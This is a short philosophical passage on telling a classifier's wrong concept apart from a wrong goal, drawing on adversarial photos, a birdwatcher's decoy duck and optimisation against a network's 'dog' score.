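For a classifier that only attaches labels, the concept-mismatch and wrong-goal readings can describe the same behaviour. We can say that it is trying to label dogs but counts the wrong pictures as dogs, or that its target is some other set of pictures that overlaps with pictures of dogs. Both descriptions predict the same answer for every possible photo, so testing it on more photos cannot decide between them.

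We can distinguish the readings if the system has some grasp of its target beyond the faulty category. The birdwatcher knows that a duck is more than an outline, so when she picks up the decoy, she says she was wrong. A general model that answers questions about pictures could correct itself in a similar way. Suppose a user asks it to name the animal in the altered photo of the dog, and it answers "cat". The user then tells it that someone has tampered with the photo and shows it a second picture of the same animal. If it used this information to correct its answer, that would be evidence that it was trying to name the animal and had failed to recognise it. An ordinary classifier cannot use such information without further training. Adversarial training can correct its answers, but it changes the category itself, so it doesn't reveal whether the network had the right target before.

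The difference between a wrong target and a wrong concept also disappears in practice when another system tries to maximise the classifier's score. A program searching for the picture that a standard network scores highest as "dog" would probably produce noise, and a better search would not bring the picture closer to a dog. The program would be optimising for the wrong target, even if the network's only fault was its concept of a dog. When the same network sorts photos from ordinary cameras, nothing is searching for its errors, and the mismatch causes only occasional mistakes.
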